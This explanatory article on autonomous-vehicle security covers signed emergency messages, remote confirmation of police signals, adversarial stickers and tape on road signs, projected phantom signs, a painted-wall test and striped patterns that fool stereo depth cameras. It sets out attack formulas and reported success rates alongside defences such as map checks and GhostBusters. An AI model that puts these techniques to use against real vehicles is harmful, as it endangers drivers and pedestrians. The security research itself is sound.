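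Geofencing could have prevented some of self-driving cars' failures to obey real authorities. Police1 reported that in December a Waymo drove through a standoff where Los Angeles officers were holding a suspect at gunpoint. A geofence around the scene would have kept the car away without it having to interpret anyone's gestures. Geofencing would be less useful for a traffic break, which moves along the freeway and may be over before anyone can map a boundary.

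A false geofencing message, sent to clear cars from an area, could do more damage than a false gesture. Someone in a police costume affects one car or a short queue, while one accepted message could remove a company's whole service from part of a city. Passengers might face long detours, and people waiting inside the area would lose their rides. The message gives an impostor no direct way to send cars through a red light, but if the fleet is large enough, many cars leaving at once could jam the surrounding streets.

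Two minutes is also very little time to investigate a suspicious message. A worker could ring the police department on a number already on file, but the line might be busy during a real emergency. Automatically verifying the sender, with registered accounts for each agency and a digital signature on each message, would be much safer. As with an order to stop, the cars could then obey first while staff phoned to confirm, and staff could cancel the order if it proved false.

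### What a signature proves

A digital signature depends on a pair of mathematically linked keys. The sender keeps the private key secret and lets anyone have the public one. The sender's device combines the private key with a message *m* to produce a signature *s*, and the receiver runs a check:

Verify(public key, *m*, *s*) = valid or invalid.

Changing even one character of the message makes the signature check fail, and nobody without the private key has a practical way to produce a valid signature.

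The receiver also has to check whose key it is. A certificate links the public key to a set of permissions and an expiry date, and carries the signature of an authority that the receiver already trusts. That authority may have a certificate from a higher authority, so the receiver follows the chain up to a root certificate stored in its software.

Digital certificates can also authenticate vehicle-to-vehicle messages, short radio broadcasts in which a car gives its position, speed and direction several times a second. Under the IEEE 1609.2 standard, a certificate can limit what its holder may announce, so an ordinary car can be denied permission to identify itself as an ambulance. Private cars change certificates often, and the certificates omit the owner's name, because otherwise anyone with a few receivers could follow a car across town.

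A valid signature proves that a device holding the certified key signed the message and that nobody has altered it since. If the message includes the time and place, the receiver can also reject a recording that someone replays later or in another town.

The signature doesn't prove that the message is true. A patrol car with a faulty satellite receiver will sign and send the wrong position. The signature also doesn't identify the person using the device. Someone who steals a patrol car can send valid messages until the authority revokes its certificate and other vehicles receive the revocation. An officer with a genuine key could also misuse it, for example to clear robotaxis from a street where a friend wants to park.

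Robotaxis should compare signed messages with their sensor data. If a message reports a fire engine 80 metres behind, the cameras and microphones should soon detect one. If they don't, even though the signature is valid, the cause could be a fault or a stolen device, and remote staff should investigate.

A missing digital signature is currently weak evidence that an emergency vehicle is fake, because few vehicles broadcast signed messages. NHTSA proposed in 2017 to require vehicle-to-vehicle radios in new American cars but later withdrew the plan. If robotaxis ignored every siren that came without a signed message, they would block real ambulances. An officer's raised hand also has no signature, and neither do the written commands that some experimental driving models follow.

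Signatures would be most useful for orders to "go". An officer could carry a certified transmitter that confirmed a hand signal, and a robotaxi could require this confirmation, or a remote worker's approval, before it crossed on red. It would still stop for anyone who plausibly looked like a traffic director, even without confirmation. Someone could use a lost transmitter to direct cars through red lights, so it should work only briefly after the officer unlocks it.

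### Asking a remote worker

Until officers carry something like that, remote assistance is the most practical way to confirm an instruction. A worker can rewind the footage to see how the person arrived, look for a patrol car or a crash, and watch how other drivers react. The worker may also be able to speak to the person through the car or phone the local police. Phoning the police is the strongest check, because a convincing costume could deceive a worker who sees the person only through the car's cameras.

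Waymo may have had remote staff confirm police hand signals from an early stage. In *Waymo shows off how it obeys a cop redirecting traffic* (2019), Brad Templeton, a writer on self-driving cars, mentioned a report that the car in the company's video had detected the hand signal but waited for the remote operations centre to confirm it. He had not been able to verify the report.

No company seems to have published how long such a confirmation takes. The closest figure comes from Phoenix, where a Waymo met a road closure for a parade, tried to go round it and ended up facing the front of the event, according to CarExpert. A police officer then directed it by hand. InsideEVs reports that Waymo told Business Insider the car pulled aside, turned round and cleared the lane within 90 seconds of its interaction with the officer. Those 90 seconds include the driving, so they are a poor measure of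 how long it took to confirm the officer's instructions.

If an officer at a busy junction is sending one car through every two seconds, a robotaxi that waits 20 seconds for approval uses up time in which ten cars could have gone through. On a freeway, a car doing 65 mph covers nearly 600 metres in 20 seconds, so its own software has to recognise a traffic break and slow the car before anyone answers.

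Delays are likely to be longest when many officers are directing traffic at once. A large power cut brings police to dark junctions across a city, and every robotaxi that reaches one may ask for help, as many did at dark traffic lights in December 2025. A person directing traffic during a power cut is much more likely to be genuine, so the cars could safely obey more signals without asking for help, but an impostor would then also have his best chance of waving a robotaxi through.

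## Altered road signs, from the 2018 stickers to tests on production cars

An altered sign keeps misleading cars after the person who altered it has left, whereas someone directing a robotaxi by hand has to stand in the road. It is also a clear case of deceived perception, because a car that mistakes a stop sign for a speed limit sign would stop if it identified the sign correctly.

Researchers have published attacks of this kind since 2017, and the early ones worked very well on recognition models tested in isolation. Production cars have mostly resisted them, although one car missed a stop sign in every run of two attacks.

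### Why a small change can fool a classifier

A classifier gives an image a score for each label it knows, such as "stop" or "yield", and picks the label with the highest score. An adversarial perturbation is a change that someone computes to make such a model err while people still read the image correctly. The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a toy classifier whose score for "stop" is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

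*s* = Σ *wᵢxᵢ*

If an attacker changes every pixel value by the same small amount *ε*, always in the direction that lowers the score, the score falls by *ε* Σ |*wᵢ*|. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values, so if every weight has a size of 0.1 and every value changes by 0.01, the score falls by about 3.1. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically shifting the score by only about 0.06. This largely explains why a computed pattern can fool a classifier that handles ordinary dirt and graffiti well.

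A neural network is not a weighted sum, but over small changes it behaves roughly like one. Its gradient, which shows how the output responds to each pixel, takes the place of the weights. An early method computes the altered image *x*′ in a single step:

*x*′ = *x* + *ε* × sign(∇*J*(*x*, *y*))

Here *J* is the loss, a number that rises as the classifier's output moves away from the correct label *y*. The sign of its gradient is +1 or −1 for each pixel value, depending on whether raising or lowering that value increases the loss.

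A pattern computed this way tends to fail on a street. The attacker can alter only the sign, not the pixels in the camera's image, and the sign's size, angle and lighting in that image vary. Printers also can't reproduce every colour.

### Stickers on a stop sign

Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, designed a method for these conditions, and presented it at a computer vision conference in 2018. They searched for a single pattern *δ* that makes the following sum as small as possible:

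*λ*‖*M* · *δ*‖ + *NPS* + average over *i* of *J*(*f*(*xᵢ* + *Tᵢ*(*M* · *δ*)), *z*)

The mask *M* equals 1 where the attacker may change the sign and 0 everywhere else. It keeps the pattern off the background, which an attacker can't control, and it can shape the stickers like graffiti, which passers-by tend to ignore. The team placed the mask by first letting the pattern spread over the whole sign and looking for where the changes concentrated.

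The first term is the size penalty, which grows as the colours inside the mask move further from the original. *λ* sets the weight of this penalty. A high *λ* gives a subtler but usually less reliable pattern.

*NPS*, the non-printability score, penalises colours that a printer cannot produce. For each colour in the pattern, the team multiplied together its distances from all the printable colours, then added up the products. If a colour is printable, one of its distances is zero, so its product is also zero.

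The last term makes the pattern work from more than one viewpoint. Each *xᵢ* is a picture of the sign from a different distance or angle or in different light. Some are real photographs, and others are copies the team digitally cropped or brightened. The function *Tᵢ* tilts and scales the pattern to match the sign in that picture. The classifier *f* then labels the result, and *J* measures how far its output is from *z*, the attacker's target label. Because the term is an average, a pattern that works only from straight ahead scores badly.

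A computer lowers the sum in small steps by following its gradient. This requires the model's internal parameters, so it is a white-box attack.

The team built two classifiers to attack. They trained LISA-CNN to recognise 17 common American signs using the LISA dataset, and it classified 91% of test images correctly. They trained GTSRB-CNN on a German benchmark after replacing its stop signs with American ones, and its accuracy was 95.7%. The laboratory tests used 15 camera positions between 5 and 40 feet from the sign. For the drive-by tests, the team filmed with a smartphone from a car travelling at up to 20 mph and checked every tenth frame.

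| Change to the stop sign | Classifier | Label the attacker wanted | Success, laboratory images | Success, drive-by frames |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 100% |
| Stickers resembling graffiti | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 66.7% | Not reported |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | LISA-CNN | Speed limit 45 | 100% | 84.8% |
| Stickers resembling abstract art | GTSRB-CNN | Speed limit 80 | 80% | 87.5% |

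An image counted as a success only if the classifier had read an unaltered sign correctly from the same position, which is a sensible control. But some successes were narrow. In the abstract-art test where every image counted as a success, LISA-CNN gave "speed limit 45" 37% confidence and "stop" 31% from one position. A car that ignored low-confidence labels might have ignored that one.

The results are now mainly of historical interest. Both classifiers were small research models, and the team cropped every image to the sign by hand before classification, which would not happen in a car. When they cropped more or less at random instead, the abstract-art stickers produced the intended label in 70% of images on LISA-CNN and 60% on GTSRB-CNN.

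### The argument over detectors

A car needs a detector that can find the sign in a whole street scene before labelling it. In July 2017, four University of Illinois researchers argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) that this made the threat much smaller. They printed altered stop signs on ordinary paper and photographed them from half a metre and from a metre and a half, to stand in for a full-sized sign a few metres away. At the shorter distance, one kind of perturbation cut the detection rate of YOLO, a widely used detector, to 45% of its rate on clean signs. At the longer distance, the detection rate was 96% of the clean rate, so the perturbation had almost no effect.

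They concluded that a car would misread such a sign only within a narrow range of distances. They added that adversarial examples might turn out to be "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could find patterns that worked from most viewpoints. The experiment was weak support for this because YOLO detected only 28% of the clean signs at the longer distance, and the perturbations came from methods that weren't designed to handle changes in distance.

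The Illinois group tested the stickers next. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs*, Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017) ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the sticker team's own photographs and videos. Both detected the altered signs about as well as real ones.

Lu and colleagues gave several reasons why a detector is harder to fool than a classifier. Its boxes are never exactly centred on the sign, so the pattern keeps shifting within the box. It also works at a higher resolution, so an attacker must change more pixels, and it can use the surroundings as evidence. They said that nobody had yet fooled a detector with a physical object, but did not claim that detectors were immune.

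That was true for about two months. In December 2017, three of the four, Lu, Sibai and Fabry, published their own attack in *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*. Their patterns reliably hid stop signs from Faster R-CNN when they added them to videos digitally. Of the three signs they printed, two fooled the detector only occasionally. The third needed a much more extreme pattern, and they suspected that poor contrast with a tree behind the sign had also helped.

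The sticker team answered the objection more fully in 2018. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2018), in *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors*, attacked YOLO v2, which divides an image into 361 cells and proposes five boxes for each. A hiding attack therefore has to suppress the stop sign in all 1,805 boxes. The team replaced the loss with the highest stop-sign probability in any box:

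*J* = max over all boxes *b* of *P*(stop sign in *b*)

Once that maximum falls below the detector's threshold, the detector no longer reports the sign. The team also varied the sign's size and position in the training scenes so the pattern would work wherever the sign appeared in the image.

Stickers hid a stop sign from the YOLO v2 detector in 85% of video frames indoors and 63.5% outdoors. A poster covering the whole sign hid it in 85.6% of frames indoors and 72.5% outdoors. The poster also fooled Faster R-CNN, a detector whose parameters the team had not used to design it, in 85.9% of frames indoors but only 40.2% outdoors. In a preliminary test, other stickers made a detector report stop signs that did not exist.

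This disproved the claim that physical patterns could not fool detectors, but the Illinois group was right that fooling them would be harder, particularly outdoors and on an unfamiliar model. The tests also covered only about the last 30 feet (9 metres) before the sign. A car at 25 mph needs roughly 15 metres to stop, so it has to detect the sign before it gets that close. Eykholt and colleagues left tests on moving vehicles and real self-driving cars to later work.

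### Tape on a speed limit sign

The security company McAfee described the best-known early test on a production car in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020; ADAS stands for advanced driver assistance systems). According to Beene's *The score was Tesla 0, electrical tape 1* (2020), McAfee's technicians put a strip of electrical tape on the "3" of a 35 mph sign, and the car's camera read the limit as 85.

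The camera was a Mobileye EyeQ3, which passed speed limits to the cruise control in some Teslas. MIT Technology Review's *Hackers can trick a Tesla into accelerating by 50 miles per hour* reports that both test cars, a Model X and a Model S from 2016, sped up, but only with traffic-aware cruise control on.

The trick did not work on Teslas with a more recent Mobileye camera, according to Dark Reading's *Researchers Fool Smart Car Camera with a 2-Inch Piece of Electrical Tape*. The newest Teslas of the time no longer used Mobileye's technology and did not seem to read speed limit signs. McAfee had told Tesla and Mobileye about the trick in the autumn of 2019, and neither announced a plan to fix the cars already on the road. Steve Povolny, who led the research, said he was not suggesting that attackers were likely to start driving cars off the road.

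The test is good evidence that a misread sign can change how a production car drives, which the sticker experiments did not measure. But it used old driver assistance hardware, and a driver could have braked. A simple check of the car's location would also have exposed the error without a better camera, because in 2020 the only American road with an 85 mph limit was a toll road in Texas.

### Thirty attacks on four cars

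McAfee had tested a single camera system, and later academic tests on production cars also covered one model each. Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024) made the first large measurement in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, presented at a security conference in February 2025. They borrowed or rented four cars from a list of five: a Tesla Model 3, a Toyota Camry, a Nissan Sentra and a Mazda CX-30 from 2023, and a Hyundai Tucson from 2024. To protect the manufacturers, they did not disclose which of the five they left out or which result belonged to which car.

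Wang and colleagues used three published hiding attacks that had already worked on models other than the one they were computed for: the 2018 attack on YOLO v2, Zhao and colleagues' *Seeing isn't Believing* (2019), and Jia and colleagues' *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). Because manufacturers keep their models secret, the team computed each pattern on two public detectors and tried both versions on the cars. None of the original teams had released its code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt all three attacks, consulting the original researchers and checking that success rates were similar or better.

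One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only the 25 mph limit, and one recognised both. The team tested six patterns against each of these five recognition functions and drove each of the 30 combinations three times.

| Car | Sign | Patterns that hid it |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | Stop | 0 of 6 |
| C2 | Stop | 2 of 6 |
| C2 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 |
| C3 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 |
| C4 | 25 mph | 0 of 6 |

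The two successful patterns, one from the 2018 attack and the other from Zhao's, hid the stop sign from C2 in all three runs. The same attacks failed completely on C2 when the team computed them on the other public detector. Jia's attack, which had fooled an unnamed production car in its original paper, failed on all four.

Overall, 6.7% of the combinations succeeded, meaning that the car failed to display the sign when the driver needed it. This result does not show whether any car would have braked. The original papers had reported an average success rate of 51.6% for their patterns on unfamiliar models, but that figure was based on frames or short stretches of road rather than complete approaches.

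Three runs are too few to establish a rate of 100%. An attack that worked on 37% of approaches would still succeed three times in a row about 5% of the time, and one that worked on 63% would fail three times in a row just as often. Wang and colleagues reply that further runs would probably have given the same results, because no combination gave mixed results, and that the light would have changed during a much longer session. The general pattern is still convincing, because 84 of the 90 attack runs failed.

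The low speed may have made the attacks look weaker than they are. For safety, the team drove at 5 mph on the roof of a car park, starting about 50 metres from the sign. This gave the cars 22 seconds to detect the sign, compared with less than four at 30 mph on an ordinary street.

The paper also overstates how much of the market it covers. It says the results apply to at least 33.2% of sign-recognition systems sold in the United States in 2023, but that figure counts every car sold by all five brands on the list, including the brand the team did not test. By the paper's own sales figures, four brands account for between about 19% and 30%, depending on which one is left out. Even that range assumes that every model from a brand uses the same system.

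### Spatial memorisation

One likely reason for the poor results is that most of the cars stored a sign after detecting it, which Wang and colleagues call spatial memorisation. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, took the sign away and waited for up to a minute. Then they drove past the spot where the sign had been. C2, C3 and C4 still displayed the sign correctly every time, while C1 never did.

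A car with spatial memorisation keeps a detected sign on its list until the car has passed the sign's position, however long that takes, whereas tracking keeps the sign for at most about three seconds after the last detection. The design makes sense because a stop sign still applies when a lorry blocks the view of it.

The sticker team had expected cars to take a majority vote over several frames. Under that rule, an attack that hid a sign in 85% of frames would nearly always succeed. With spatial memorisation, the attacker has to hide the sign for the whole approach, because a single detection can be enough for the car to store it.

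Suppose an attack hides a stop sign in 95% of frames, the car has 20 frames in which it could detect the sign, and one detection is enough. If the frames are independent, the chance of hiding the sign throughout is

0.95²⁰ = 0.36, or 36%.

The effect on a false sign is the opposite. If a pattern registers as a stop sign in only 5% of frames, the chance that it does so at least once in 20 is

1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64, or 64%.

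So a hiding attack with a very high success rate in individual frames fails on most approaches, while an appearing attack with a very low rate succeeds on most of them.

The 36% and 64% figures show the direction of the effect better than its size, because they treat the frames as independent. Real frames taken a twentieth of a second apart look almost identical, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next. If the 20 frames amounted to only four independent views, the hiding attack would succeed on 81% of approaches and the appearing attack on 19%. The hiding attack would also be easier, and the appearing attack harder, if the car needed several detections before storing a sign.

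Memory alone can't explain the results on the four cars. C1 had no such memory and still resisted all six patterns, while C2 remembered stop signs perfectly but missed them under two attacks. How well a car's detector handles a pattern in the first place must also matter. Wang and colleagues describe memorisation only as one potential major factor, and tests on four cars can't support a much stronger claim.

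### Scoring an approach instead of a frame

Most earlier papers averaged the success rate over all frames or distances. Wang and colleagues illustrate the problem with an attack that never works in the first half of the car's approach and always works in the second, for an average of 50%. If the car remembers the signs it detects, a hiding attack with this pattern succeeds on 0% of approaches, because the car stores the real sign during the first half. An appearing attack with the same pattern succeeds on 100%, because the car stores the false sign during the second half.

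They therefore proposed two measures for a whole approach, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks:

SysHA = Π *fᵢ*^(*m*/*n*)

SysAA = 1 − Π (1 − *fᵢ*)^(*m*/*n*)

Researchers divide the car's approach to the sign into *n* distance ranges, and *fᵢ* is the share of frames in range *i* in which the attack works. The car has *m* = *d*/(*vt*) separate chances to store a sign, where *d* is the distance at which it normally detects the sign, *v* is its speed, and *t* is how long it must detect a sign before storing it. The exponent *m*/*n* spreads those chances evenly over the ranges. SysHA is the product of the success rates, because the attack has to work every time. SysAA is 1 minus the chance that the attack fails every time.

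If *fᵢ* is the same for both kinds of attack, SysAA is never lower than SysHA, because an attack that works at every chance also works at one of them. For example, with five chances and a 50% success rate at each, SysHA is about 3% and SysAA about 97%.

The next table shows how the three hiding attacks scored on stop signs. The "known model" columns give the results when the attacker computed the pattern on the detector being tested. The "other models" columns give the average results for six detectors unfamiliar to the attacker.

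| Attack | Frames, known model | Approaches, known model | Frames, other models | Approaches, other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 detector attack | 56.8% | 6.6% | 42.6% | 14.5% |
| Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% | 35.7% | 11.0% |

All three attacks seem reasonably effective by the old measure when the attacker knows the model, but only Zhao's does by the new one. Oddly, the other two score better on unfamiliar detectors, probably because the new measure depends heavily on the worst distance range. The 2018 attack hid the sign from its own target in nearly every frame beyond 20 metres but in only 10% of frames between 5 and 10 metres, which was enough to ruin its score.

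The new measure also reverses the ranking of two attacks in Zhao's paper. When the attacker knew the model, the hiding attack did about three times as well as the appearing attack frame by frame. Over whole approaches, however, the appearing attack succeeded 87.6% of the time and the hiding attack 45.1%. On models the attacker didn't know, the appearing attack succeeded 64.2% of the time and the hiding attack 12.4%.

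Zhao's design that puts a small pattern inside a larger one, so that a false sign works from both near and far, also made little difference over a whole approach. It raised the average success rate per frame by about 22 percentage points, but the rate per approach only from 98.2% to 100%, because detectors already picked up the simpler pattern at some point on nearly every approach.

These scores are estimates, not measurements on cars. The formulas treat a car's chances as independent, and nobody outside the manufacturers knows *t*. For the 2018 attack at 30 mph, the SysHA formula gives about 15% if the car needs a full second to store a sign, but only 2% if it needs half a second. Wang and colleagues averaged over values of *t* from a twentieth of a second to one second. They note that the average for unfamiliar detectors, 12.6%, is fairly close to the 6.7% they found on real cars. However,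 the 6.7% comes from two successes in 30, which is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 1% and 22%.

The study did not test misreadings like those in the sticker and McAfee experiments, in which the car detects a sign but gives it the wrong label. How memory affects such misreadings depends on what the car does when two readings disagree. If it keeps the first reading, the attack has to work from far away. If a later reading replaces the first, a speed limit attack has to work just before the car passes the sign.

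### Newer attacks

Some attacks described in 2026 don't alter the sign's surface. The mirror trick in Gupta and Passerone's review, for example, uses reflected sunlight, which leaves nothing for a road crew to find but requires sunny weather and a person there with the mirror. Other attackers project an image of a sign, or write an instruction for a model that can read text.

Researchers have also begun to compute patterns for a sequence of frames, as *Still Camouflage, Moving Illusion* does for a camouflaged vehicle. A sign attack designed this way could aim to keep the sign hidden from the car throughout its approach, and might do better against spatial memorisation than the three older attacks. No one appears to have repeated the test on production cars with attacks from 2026, so the 6.7% figure describes older methods on cars that are now two or three years old.

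Appearing attacks probably deserve more attention. The production-car study tested only hiding attacks on its four vehicles, even though its own analysis suggests that getting a car to detect a false sign is easier than hiding a real one.

### Checking signs against a stored map

A robotaxi can stop at a junction where its map records a stop sign, even if its cameras don't detect one. A needless stop delays the car by only a few seconds, so it should follow the map unless it has very good evidence that the sign is gone.

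The cars in the 2025 study probably had no such check. Wang and colleagues looked at the websites and manuals of 13 brands with sign recognition. For 12 of them, including every brand they tested, they found no mention of any source except the camera. A map could not have helped on the car park roof anyway, because the signs there were temporary.

A map protects well against attacks on permanent signs. Suppose an attack hides a sign from the cameras on 36% of approaches, as in the worked example, and the map lacks 2% of signs. If the two failures are unrelated, the car misses the sign on only 0.7% of approaches. But the map gives almost no protection for new signs. If an attacker chooses one that went up last week, or a temporary one at a work zone, the car misses it on 36% of approaches, as it would without a map.

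Maps help much less against a false sign. As with the T-shirt in Arizona, the car can't safely ignore a stop sign just because the map lacks it. Memory makes this worse, because if the car detects a false sign even briefly, it may keep the sign on its list until it has driven past.

A cautious car could obey the lower of the speed limits on the map and the sign. It would have ignored McAfee's 85 and kept to 35, and it would still slow down for a genuine temporary limit. An attacker could still make it crawl along a fast road by faking a low limit, so if the limit drops sharply with no road works in view, the car should slow down gradually and query remote staff.

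### Crashes

No public report appears to attribute a road crash to a sign that someone altered to fool a car's software. This is fairly good evidence that such crashes are rare, at least among robotaxis, whose cameras record the approach to every sign. The evidence is weaker for cars with driver assistance, because an investigator might mistake a few stickers on a stop sign for graffiti and blame the driver.

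An attacker who wants cars to miss a stop sign can also cover it with a bag or take it down. This is easier than computing a pattern, and it works on every make of camera and on human drivers. A robotaxi with the sign on its map would then be more likely to stop than a person who had never driven there.

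## Projected images and patterns that mislead cameras

A false stop sign can be made of light alone. In 2020, researchers in Israel reported that two driver assistance systems reacted to images of signs and people from a projector or a screen. Since then, other teams have used light and patterns to make camera software misjudge how far away a car is or fail to detect it.

### People and signs made of light

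In *Phantom of the ADAS*, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020) define a phantom as a visual object without depth that a driver assistance system treats as real. They tested the Tesla Model X, with two generations of Tesla's onboard computer, and the Mobileye 630, an add-on camera that warns the driver but cannot brake the car.

For the pedestrian test, the team projected a picture of a person onto a closed road and drove the Tesla towards the picture with the cruise control set at 18 mph. The Tesla treated the picture as an obstacle and braked to 14 mph. The Mobileye camera issued a false notification when the team projected a road sign.

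The team also measured how long an image had to last for the car to detect it. They placed a white screen two metres in front of the Tesla and projected stop signs onto it for between one video frame (about 41 milliseconds) and one second. The car detected every sign that lasted longer than 416 milliseconds. Vumetric's *Split-Second Phantom Images Fool Autopilots* (2020) gives the same figure for the Tesla and an eighth of a second (125 milliseconds) for the Mobileye camera. The project's website gives 125 milliseconds for the Tesla, but that is probably the Mobileye figure.

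To avoid hacking a real billboard, Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2021), in *Demo*, stood a 42-inch television in the middle of a campus road and played a McDonald's advertisement on it. A stop sign appeared in one corner for half a second. Tesla's Autopilot detected the sign and stopped the car in the middle of the road.

An attacker who broke into an internet-connected billboard could do this from another country and leave no evidence at the roadside. The team also suggested mounting a projector on a drone, but local flight rules kept them from trying it. *bAdvertisement* (2022) applies the idea to printed advertisements. The attacker breaks into a printing house's network and adds a faint road sign to an advertisement before it is printed. A driver assistance camera may detect the sign even though the printers and passing drivers don't notice it.

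### Why a detector accepts a picture

A detector learns from photographs in which people have labelled the signs, cars and pedestrians, until it can reliably find those objects in new photographs. A projected stop sign has the outline, colours and lettering of a real one, so it matches what the detector has learned to find. The detector could learn the difference only if its training photographs included projections labelled as fake, and the usual collections had none. For the same reason, when the team tried a standard detector on street advertisements, it drew boxes round the people pictured in them.

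A human driver knows things that the detector's training labels don't contain, for example that a stop sign in the corner of a burger advertisement isn't a real one. You can't tell from the detector's accuracy on ordinary test photographs that it lacks this knowledge, because those photographs, like the ones it was trained on, don't contain fakes.

The Model X also had radar and ultrasonic sensors, which measure distance with sound. Neither should have detected anything where the pedestrian seemed to be, yet the car braked. The project's website suggests that Tesla follows a "better safe than sorry" policy, under which the car acts on the camera's detection even if no other sensor confirms it. That is a guess about Tesla's software, but the policy would be sensible. Ultrasonic sensors reach only a few metres, and radar can miss a person, so a car that waited for confirmation might hit someone.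 The arithmetic for traffic cones also supports this policy.

### Four checks on a suspicious sign

Nassi and his co-authors wanted a countermeasure that needed only the camera. Their system, GhostBusters, runs after the detector has found a sign, and passes the image to four small neural networks:

- The light network receives the brightness of each pixel. A projected sign usually gives off more light than a real one reflects.
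- The surface network receives the sign itself in full colour, where bricks or leaves may show through a projection.
- The context network receives the surroundings with the sign blanked out, and estimates whether a sign belongs there. The team trained it on pictures of places that had signs and places that didn't.
- The depth network receives the movement of each part of the image between frames.

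The depth check works because nearby things move across the image faster than distant ones as the car drives forward. For a stationary point, the outward speed in the image is

*u* = *xv*/*Z*,

where *x* is the point's distance from the spot in the image that the car is heading towards, *v* is the car's speed and *Z* is how far ahead the point lies. Different parts of a real street have different values of *Z*, so they move at different rates. A projection on a wall facing the car has nearly the same *Z* everywhere. This check is weaker for road signs, because a real sign is flat too, and the other three networks have to make up for it.

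A fifth network combines the internal outputs of the other four and decides whether the sign is real. On 5,108 test images, GhostBusters caught 99.4% of the phantoms without rejecting any real sign. A single network that the team trained for the same job caught 97.6%. Checking a sign took 1.2 milliseconds, which is fast enough for a moving car. The system also resisted computed patterns designed to fool it much better than any of its four networks did alone, because one network often detects a change that fools another.

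The team also reports that phantoms succeeded against seven sign detectors between 81.2% and 99.7% of the time without GhostBusters, and 0.01% of the time with it. The 0.01% is hard to reconcile with the first result, in which 0.6% of phantoms got past the check. The team elsewhere describes an average fall from about 90% to below 1%, which fits that result better.

The absence of false alarms is also less reassuring than it sounds, because the team tuned the decision threshold to achieve it. Even if all 5,108 test images had shown real signs, zero false alarms would be compatible with an error rate of about 1 in 1,700. At that rate, a fleet that passed a million real signs a day would reject nearly 600 of them. Rejecting a real stop sign is usually worse than obeying a fake one, so when a sign fails a check like this, the car should probably slow down and look again rather than ignore the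 sign.

The test images came from night drives past real signs and projections on nine surfaces. They didn't include televisions, printed advertisements or projected pedestrians, so the 99.4% result doesn't apply to the team's own billboard attack. A hidden sign printed on paper would reflect light much as a real sign does, so the light check would be less useful.

The team published these results in 2020, after keeping Tesla and Mobileye informed by email from May to October 2019. No one appears to have published a repeat on either company's current systems. Today's models may well have been trained on examples of billboards and projections, but some manufacturers have since removed radar and ultrasonic sensors, so their cars must detect depth errors from camera images alone. LiDAR gives a robotaxi better evidence, since a projected pedestrian returns no points above the road surface. A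 brief phantom could still have a lasting effect on a car that stores the signs it detects, as most cars in the sign study did.

### The painted wall

A picture can also hide an obstacle. In March 2025 the YouTuber Mark Rober put up a lightweight wall painted to look like the road behind it. He drove a Tesla Model Y at it on Autopilot, and the car went through the wall at about 40 mph. A second car, which used LiDAR, stopped.

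Critics objected that Rober had tested Autopilot rather than Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced system. That objection is sound, and some viewers could have taken the result as a verdict on both. Critics also noted that the LiDAR's manufacturer had supplied the comparison car, and that Autopilot seemed to switch off just before the impact. The switch-off matters less, because a car at 40 mph needs about 23 metres to brake to a halt and covers only nine in half a second. If Autopilot switched off half a second before the wall, it had already failed to brake in time.

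Another YouTuber soon repeated the test with Full Self-Driving. An older Model Y reportedly failed to react to the wall, while a newer Cybertruck stopped. One run with each car can't establish how reliable either system is, but the Cybertruck's stop suggests that a camera-only car can detect such a wall.

The cameras had evidence that the wall was near in how fast points on it moved across the image. Suppose a car is travelling at 10 metres per second towards a wall 20 metres ahead, painted with a hill that should be 100 metres away. A point on a real hill, 100 pixels from the centre of the image, would move outwards at 10 pixels per second. The painted point would move at 50 pixels per second because the wall is five times closer. The picture therefore looks right from one position and increasingly wrong as the car approaches, but only software that compares frames can detect this.

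Flat pictures that look solid can also fool software that estimates depth. *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation* (2025) reports that they fooled leading methods, including those that use one camera, two cameras or several views. Methods with two or more views can use geometry to detect a flat picture, so their failure suggests that they also rely on learned patterns in how scenes usually look. The paper's remedy is to use a vision-language model's common-sense knowledge about the scene to decide how far to trust each depth estimate.

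### How two cameras judge distance

A stereo camera is a pair of cameras side by side. A nearby object appears at noticeably different positions in the two images, while a distant one appears in almost the same place. The difference in pixels is called the disparity, *d*, and the distance follows from it:

*Z* = *fB*/*d*

Here *B* is the gap between the two cameras and *f* is the focal length in pixels, which expresses how strongly the lens magnifies.

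The difficult step is finding the same point in both images. A simple program takes a small patch from the left image, slides it along the same row of the right image and adds up the differences in brightness at each position:

*C*(*d*) = Σ |*L*(*x*) − *R*(*x* − *d*)|

*L* and *R* are the brightness values in the left and right images, and the sum runs over the patch. The program picks the disparity with the lowest total. This works well on a number plate or a dented bumper, because only one position matches well.

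A striped patch can match the other image in several places. If the stripes repeat every *P* pixels, shifting the patch by *P* gives almost the same total, so *d*, *d* + *P* and *d* − *P* all look like good matches. For a hypothetical camera with an *fB* of 200, a car 20 metres away has a true disparity of 10 pixels. If the stripes repeat every five pixels, the program may choose 5 or 15 instead, and report the car at 40 metres or at about 13. The error is much larger when the program chooses the smaller disparity, because distance is proportional to 1/*d*.

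With ideal images, the three matches would score equally. But real cameras divide the scene into pixels, and the edges of the stripes fall differently on the two cameras' pixel grids. Calibration software then straightens the images so that their rows line up, which slightly changes the brightness values again. *Illusion of Depth* (Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues, 2026) traces the weakness to these two processes. The small differences they create can make a false match score better than the true one, and an attacker can control which false distance the camera reports by choosing the pattern.

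The team found the weakness in two standard matching programs, three neural networks, a model that combines stereo with LiDAR, and two commercial stereo cameras. On one of the cameras, the ZED2, a pattern could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. Unlike in most of the sign attacks, the attacker doesn't need to know a neural network's parameters.

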